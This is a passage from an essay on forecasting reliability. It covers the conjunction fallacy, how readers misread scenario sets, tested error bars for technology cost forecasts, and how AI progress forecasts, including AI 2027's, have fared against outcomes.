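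Numbers calculated from a borrowed number can also look like findings. According to the companion paper's abstract, one policy would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Under this policy, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI at the usual speed, which takes a smaller share of its chips because it has more of them by then, and uses the rest for more safety research.

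The policy divides the total hazard in the model by about 17, so anyone who quotes the 8% is still relying on the imaginary assessors' 75%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, which Gan also tries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same policy with equally productive research would leave a risk of about 1.7%.

Journalists often list such probabilities side by side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported a 99.99% chance of doom from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Axios included Hinton's caveat that anyone giving such an estimate is "just making a wild guess", but people who copy the list can easily leave that out.

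### Why a detailed story seems likely

Readers who understand what an author meant can still overestimate how likely a scenario is, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one. Judging the combination to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known experiments on how added detail can make a scenario seem more probable are by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the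 second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, the researchers had another 119 students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Asking people which statement they would bet on reduced the error rate to 56%. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same error on the rating scale.

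Expertise did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is rare in such patients and shortness of breath is common. In five problems of this kind, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

The forecasting experiments are the closest to AI scenarios. In July 1982, the researchers recruited 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations.

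| Event in 1983 | Who estimated it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: dramatic price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although the added detail could only make the event less likely. The shorter version of the flood scenario covered floods from any cause, anywhere in North America.

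Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the causal link matters. They asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the person over 55 was a different man, only 29% chose the combination.

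Later work suggests that the fallacy is easier to reduce than the Linda result implies. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found fewer errors when they paid people for correct answers, and far fewer when people could discuss the problem in small groups. These findings apply less to readers of scenarios. People answering the Linda problem saw both statements and could notice that one included the other, while someone reading *AI 2027* is more like a forecaster in Istanbul who was shown only the longer version.

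A scenario can still be a good reason to raise an estimate. Some of the forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations may never have thought of Poland, and learning of a new route to an outcome should make the outcome seem more likely. But forecasters then have to raise their estimate for the outcome by any route and keep it above their estimate for the scenario.

A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening as written. For it to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

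That 11% is the probability of one path. Concluding that the ending has only an 11% chance would be just as wrong, because other paths may lead to it. *AI 2027* gives its AI a specific set of goals, to which Lifland remembers assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He and his coauthors did not think that a takeover depended on those exact goals.

People also tend to underestimate the probability of an event that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a plan faces ten unrelated obstacles and each has a 5% chance of stopping it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A story in which each step goes as expected leaves out all ten obstacles.

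Scenario writers run into the same problem when they try to be realistic. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who picks the most likely event each month will never include anything extraordinary, although the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. The authors tried to avoid making their story too normal, and Lifland thinks they should have gone further. But any particular surprise they added would have been improbable, and critics could have pointed that out.

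Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They warned that using them as the main way to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading".

### When readers count scenarios

Publishing several scenarios makes it clearer that none of them is the prediction, but readers can then mistake the share of scenarios with some outcome for its probability. Unlike a probability distribution, a set of scenarios covers only the futures that someone chose to write about. Suppose a group publishes three scenarios, with AGI arriving in 2028, 2032 and 2045. A reader who treats them as equally likely gives AGI by 2030 a one in three chance. If the group adds a second version of the 2028 scenario, that reader's estimate rises to a half without any new evidence.

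*AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors feared that a single ending would make them look too confident in it. They considered the ending in which AI takes over more likely, but a reader who judged only by the number of endings would give each a 50% probability.

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to assign probabilities to them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that governments need to know how likely severe warming is to decide how much to spend on preventing it. He expected that if experts did not tell them, they would guess, and might treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which the IPCC had never claimed.

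Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain world* (2001). They argued that scientists can attach probabilities to natural processes that they can measure repeatedly, but future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. A scenario shows what follows if people make certain choices. In their view, using an expert's guess as its probability would hide the uncertainty behind a number with no basis.

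Schneider's worry about readers proved justified with RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate scientists adopted for research. In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers and journalists often presented the pathway as what would happen without new climate policies. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it assumed that coal use would increase about fivefold by 2100. Hausfather and Peters thought the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They asked scientists to label the pathway clearly as a worst case.

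Other researchers defended continued use of RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues pointed out in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to the pathway. This match supports using RCP8.5 for the next few decades more than for 2100, because most of the pathway's extra coal use comes later.

Readers invented probabilities even though official ones were withheld. This does not refute Grübler and Nakicenovic, because official probabilities could also have been wrong, and they would have carried the IPCC's authority. A label such as "unlikely worst case" is a compromise that rules out the most damaging misreading without requiring anyone to know whether the chance is 3% or 10%.

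*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Part of this already happens with terrorism. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The scenario was detailed enough to include the wind speed. In the passage quoted in *Dark Speculation*, the government did not ask how likely the attack was.

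They expect this process to produce better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. They support this with a mathematical model that uses assumed costs and risks, not with a record of forecasts. They also acknowledge that nobody can list every way AI might cause a catastrophe, so even perfect probabilities for the written scenarios would leave out the ones nobody had imagined.

Keeping the underwriters separate removes one bias, since they would have no attachment to the stories. But the forecasters in Istanbul had no attachment to the story about Poland either, and it still raised their estimates. The writers' preference for vivid, detailed scenarios could make this worse. As a safeguard, a second group of underwriters could estimate the chance of the same loss from any cause without seeing the story. If their estimate were lower than the first group's, the detail would have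 misled someone.

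## Technology cost forecasts whose error bars were tested

Cost forecasts provide the best evidence that long-range technology forecasts can have reliable error bars. A solar module cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. But the price of coal had risen and fallen for a century and a half without a lasting trend, and nuclear electricity had become more expensive, so there was reason to doubt that solar prices would keep falling. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the probability that solar prices would continue to fall, after checking how often the same method would have been wrong about dozens of other products, from transistors to beer.

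### A random walk with a trend

Their forecasting rule takes the average yearly change in a product's cost over the past m years and assumes that the cost will keep changing at that rate. They work with the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y next year = y this year + drift + shock

where the drift is the long-run trend and the shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from an ordinary trend line because shocks last. If a shortage makes a product dearer this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price and does not expect a return to the old line.

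A forecast for T years ahead can miss because of new shocks or because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. The variances of independent shocks add up, so T years of them contribute K²T. The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by T, which multiplies its variance by T². Together,

error variance = K²(T + T²/m)

For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, so the standard error is √30, or about 5.5, times K. If the forecaster knew the true drift, the standard error would be about 3.2 times K.

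| Years ahead | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated from 33 changes | Drift estimated from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0K | 1.0K | 1.1K |
| 5 | 2.2K | 2.4K | 3.2K |
| 10 | 3.2K | 3.6K | 5.5K |
| 20 | 4.5K | 5.7K | 10.0K |

Once the forecast looks further ahead than the forecaster has looked back, doubt about the trend matters more than future shocks.

The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few changes, and will make the error bars too narrow if costs happened to fluctuate less than usual in those years. Student's t-distribution allows for this because it has fatter tails than the bell curve. With five changes, 95% of errors should fall within 2.8 estimated standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a bell curve.

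Dividing each forecast error by its own estimated standard error makes very different products comparable. K is 0.24 for transistors and 0.02 for milk, so their raw errors can't be compared directly. After this scaling, a ten-year error for transistors and a two-year error for milk should both follow the same Student t distribution. Farmer and Lafond could therefore pool the errors for all products and horizons and test them together.

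### Thousands of forecasts about the past

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they made hindcasts from the six latest costs (five yearly changes) and compared them with the actual later costs. The data allowed 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks are not independent, and that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They let a fraction of each shock carry over into the next year, which widens the long-range error bars by roughly a third when the fraction is 0.63. With that correction, the errors grew much as predicted over horizons of one to 20 years, and their distribution was close to the Student curve.

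Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the errors match, so they fitted the overall width of the error bars to the same hindcasts that they used to test it. The rest of the test is more convincing, because adjusting one number could not have guaranteed a good match at 20 different horizons. But when they estimated the fraction directly from the cost series, the average was only 0.25, which was too small to explain the errors. This gap suggests that the correction may also be making up for other faults in the model. Farmer and Lafond think it likely that the right fraction differs between technologies.

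A Monte Carlo simulation of the original model would also have produced error bars that were too narrow, and more runs would not have revealed the problem. The hindcasts revealed it and showed how much wider the error bars had to be. Some of the cost series change trend abruptly, which the model does not account for. The hindcast errors include the resulting misses, so the corrected error bars cover some of the structural uncertainty that a simulation leaves out.

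The number of hindcasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Milk production in the United States has by far the longest series (79 years) and accounts for a third of the 8,212 hindcasts and a fifth of the 6,391. Only 26 of the 53 series are long enough for even one ten-year hindcast, and only nine for a 20-year one. Farmer and Lafond also tried horizons of up to 73 years, but every hindcast beyond 34 years is about milk. They found that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference, and they allowed for the overlap between hindcasts by running the same test on thousands of simulated datasets. Even so, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and the evidence is much better for ten years than for 20. Beyond 11 years, the forecasts also show signs of bias, with progress somewhat slower than predicted.

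### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules in 2030. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Starting from $0.82 in 2013, the median for 2030 is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

in 2013 dollars. The standard error of the logarithm is 1.03, which gives a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction for related shocks, the same calculation gives 1.3%.

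It is too early to score the 2030 forecast, but the same method gives a median of $0.22 per watt for 2026, with a 95% range from $0.04 to $1.21. Chinese modules for export cost $0.109 per watt in late July 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). After adjusting for roughly 40% inflation since 2013, that is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars, near the 11th percentile of the forecast. The export price was lower in October 2025, at $0.089 before adjusting for inflation, also according to pv magazine.

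American buyers paid far more, an average of 33 cents in December 2025 according to S&P Global, after months of rising prices and new tariffs. That is about 24 cents in 2013 dollars, close to the median. Farmer and Lafond's series used average selling prices, which match neither the American price nor the lower one exactly. The forecast has held up so far on either price, but a price could easily fall within a range whose top is almost 30 times its bottom. The reason to trust the 5% is the method's record on other technologies.

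Other modellers did much worse on solar. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and none reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade.

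The teams could reply that they had published projections, not forecasts. Way and colleagues accept the distinction and conclude that nobody should have treated the numbers as conditional forecasts. They think a likely reason for the error is that modellers had set limits by judgement, such as a "floor" on the cost of solar power. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Without such limits, the models tend to project solar power being built faster than seems physically or socially possible. Epoch AI had a similar choice with GATE and left its optional brakes off by default. The solar case shows that a limit can make a model's output more believable but less accurate, though it doesn't show that leaving the brakes off was right for GATE.

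### Costs that depend on production

Farmer and Lafond's rule uses only the passage of time. Many engineers instead use an experience curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate a fall of 23% per doubling.

Lafond and colleagues derived error bars for this method too. If total production grows at a constant rate, the formula reduces to K²(T + T²/m). Production grew smoothly for most of their 51 products, so the two methods made nearly the same forecasts and usually erred in the same direction. The experience curve was only slightly better. They also checked calibration with the probability integral transform, which gives the position of each outcome within its forecast distribution. The positions were about as evenly spread as in data simulated from the model.

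However, Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts conditional on production, using the actual production figures for the forecast years. Anyone who uses an experience curve to forecast the cost of solar modules in 2035 must also forecast how many modules the world will make by then, and the tested error bars do not include that uncertainty. These error bars are more useful to a government that can decide how much to build, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this.

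New technologies have too little history to show which version of the experience curve is right. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that splits water to make hydrogen. A modeller can assume, for example, that manufacturers learn from everyone's production or mainly from production in their own region. The paper finds that such choices can change the projected cost considerably, even if each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage.

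Adding more information to a forecasting rule can also make it worse. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests predictions of whether the frontier of a technological capability would advance in a given year. One model used four facts about each frontier's history, and another added 20 indicators of the products on the market. Each made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023. In most years the larger model was worse at ranking advances by likelihood, and the advances it considered highly likely happened less often than it predicted.

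### Experts against formulas

Experts know things that a cost series doesn't contain, such as which factories are under construction. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether such knowledge improves forecasts. They took probability ranges that experts had given for the costs of energy technologies, made forecasts from the same period with four versions of the two rules, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. They had enough data for six technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists as nuclear electricity, onshore and offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser.

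The formulas' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas'. This looks like overconfidence, because experts who are wrong more often should give wider ranges.

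Both groups were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, actual costs in 2019 were below the median forecasts. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. They also show that error bars tested on many unrelated products can be right on average over decades and still fail for a whole group of related technologies at once.

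The comparison covered at most ten years, and in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team warned against concluding that formulas usually beat experts. Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The check covered only three technologies, and the researchers already knew how their costs had developed.

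### The technologies that did not get cheaper

The most serious objection to these tests is that they mostly include successes. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the evidence of improvement was too weak. These included crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose which technologies to drop by looking at each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a real forecaster could not have seen.

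Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of their dataset and got similar results. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few technologies, but every half still consists of technologies that improved. The original database has a similar problem, because its compilers took the series from published studies, and researchers are more likely to write about a product that became cheap than about one that disappeared. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own dataset, which is almost the same, probably has a "strong sample bias". Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list biased data selection, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions among the common faults of technology forecasts in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*.

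This matters less for technologies with a long record of falling costs. By 2013, solar modules had been getting cheaper for more than three decades, so a forecaster could already tell that they belonged with the improving technologies. A product whose cost has fallen for only five years might belong to either group, so the tested error bars probably understate the chance of a lasting reversal.

Later work has more data but a similar difficulty. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) studied 120 histories of how technologies spread, most of which grow quickly at first and then level off. The forecasts were well calibrated when tested on past data. But Wagenvoort removed the years in which a technology was dying out and included only histories that covered a complete curve. A forecaster halfway up a curve can't know whether the technology will complete it.

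### What carries over to AI

In Thompson and Smith's terms, the price of solar modules in 2030 is a climate-like question, because the answer comes only once and many years later. Farmer and Lafond made it more like a weather forecast by asking the same question about 53 technologies and many starting years. They could do this because people had recorded the same quantity for many products, and each year brought new outcomes. They applied one fixed rule to every product, so nobody could adjust an individual forecast after seeing the result.

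Some of the inputs to AI forecasts meet these conditions. The cost of computing is the best example, and the dataset already includes transistors, memory chips and hard drives. The price of running an AI model of a given ability could be another. Forecasters should expect wide error bars, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. On average,

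K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

with the rate measured in logarithms. Suppose that the price of some AI service has halved every year for five years. The rate is 0.69, so K would be about 0.55, and the standard error of a five-year forecast would be 0.55 × √10 = 1.7. That is a factor of 5.6. The central forecast is a 32-fold fall in price, but one standard error either way runs from a 6-fold fall to a 180-fold one. The uncertainty is worth about two and a half years of progress, so the date at which the price will reach a chosen level is uncertain by about that much in each direction. The correction for related shocks would add more than a quarter to this.

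Benchmark scores are harder to use because a score cannot rise above 100%, and researchers replace a benchmark when AI has nearly solved it. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with television sets, which became better as well as cheaper. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, but it is a single series, and other measures of AI ability would probably rise and fall with it. People may also mostly keep plotting the benchmarks on which AI has improved, which would repeat the selection problem.

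Even a perfect forecast of these trends would not show when Automated Coder will arrive, because a modeller would still have to guess the threshold the trends must reach. Hindcasts cannot test that guess, because Automated Coder has never happened.

If AI speeds up AI research, this feedback will change the drift itself, and using a longer history could make the forecast worse. In Farmer and Lafond's main test, errors shrank as they used more years of history, up to the 16 they tried, as one would expect if trends are stable. But they also cite studies in which progress in computing accelerated over the long run, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. An acceleration that slow hardly affects a ten-year forecast, but the AI Futures Model allows for one that takes a few years. Hindcasts about chemicals, milk and solar modules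 can't show how wide the error bars should be for a change that fast.

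## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, usually without saying how sure they were. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these predictions and found that more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Some of the predicted dates have passed without human-level AI arriving, but nobody can check the calibration of a date given without a probability, because the forecaster could have meant anything from a hunch to near certainty.

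Katja Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers and ask them for probabilities. In 2022 the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later that date was 2047. The date for automating all human labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 69 years after machines become better and cheaper at everything. Some of that gap may be the time companies would need to adopt the machines, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that reframing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can score either survey's forecasts yet, and the 13-year shift between them does not prove that the earlier ones were miscalibrated, because ChatGPT came out in between and forecasters should change their minds when they learn something.

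Grace had also asked about nearer milestones, such as beating the best players at StarCraft. The 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming progressed faster.

### Tournaments on AI progress

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, and about 30% of the AI forecasts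 scored zero or less. AI questions may simply be harder, since the score rewards narrow forecasts and some quantities are easier to narrow down than others. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

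| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models raise all four scores together, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The results favour the experts over the superforecasters but don't show that the experts were calibrated, since all four outcomes happened and the experts had given them an average probability of 25%.

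Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The participants were also not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

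### One year ahead

Forecasts for 2025 did better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of that year. The 421 people who answered were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

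| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
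| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven results were above the median forecast and two were below. If the medians were perfectly calibrated and the questions unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time, so there is no sign of a general bias. But this comparison tests only the median of each forecast. Two people with the same median of $16 billion for revenue would look identical in the table, even if one gave a 5% chance of revenue above $30 billion and the other gave 30%.

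The miss on revenue was partly the organisers' fault, because their starting figure for OpenAI was four months old. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. However, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even if they had started from the correct total, tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

The organisers also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A score based on only three questions means very little, since independent events with those probabilities would all happen 12% of the time. A fourth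 question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel began with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Few of its questions have final answers, but some forecasts have already failed. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the survey results came out.

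The apparent error of almost five years is based on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and a score of 14% corresponds to about two. The four previous leaders had solved only one each, and three different problems among them. The experts were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how pessimistic they were.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports another forecast, which comes due this month. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have known this, so the forecast will be slightly less impressive if it is accurate and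 a more serious error if it is not.

### Forecasts about famous mathematical problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the time LEAP surveyed its panel in August and September 2025. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

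In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

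A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less, so the first group had given the result at least five times the probability that the second had. Many of the optimists had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. One sceptic quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Other sceptics argued from the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate implies about a 9% chance that anyone would solve another problem by the end of 2027, almost the same as the median expert's figure for AI.

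Some of the low forecasts may reflect the prize rules. Several sceptics pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which would make 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has even stricter conditions, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the Riemann proof, so the proof might count for the panel's question but not for this one. In a third version, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%.

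The Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still far from 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The logarithmic penalty for giving 0.05% to an event that happens is 7.6, compared with 0.7 for giving it 50%.

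Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise like this. Within a week, traders on a prediction market went from a 5% chance to a more than 50% chance that another Millennium problem, P versus NP, would be solved before 2028. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was too large.

A fair test of forecasters' calibration would include every problem for which they gave a probability, including those they correctly expected to stay open. People are discussing the Riemann hypothesis forecast only because it failed so badly, so it would be a mistake to judge calibration from it. The panel's questions are better evidence than the headlines because the organisers chose them before anyone knew the answers.

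### How AI 2027 has been doing

*AI 2027* contains many specific predictions, and its authors have graded them twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates how fast the world was moving compared with the story, where a pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and in the story the leading company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, though, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

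The overall pace was about 65%, but this depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors did not want these to dominate, so they first averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is reasonable, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. It also affects the dates a good deal. Stretching the story's calendar from April 2025 gives these dates:

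| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for this pushed the 65% dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors had to decide what they had predicted before they could assign some of the grades. METR's time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the erroneous graph they had published with the story. AI's speed-up of research was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's start, so this item compares two of their own estimates.

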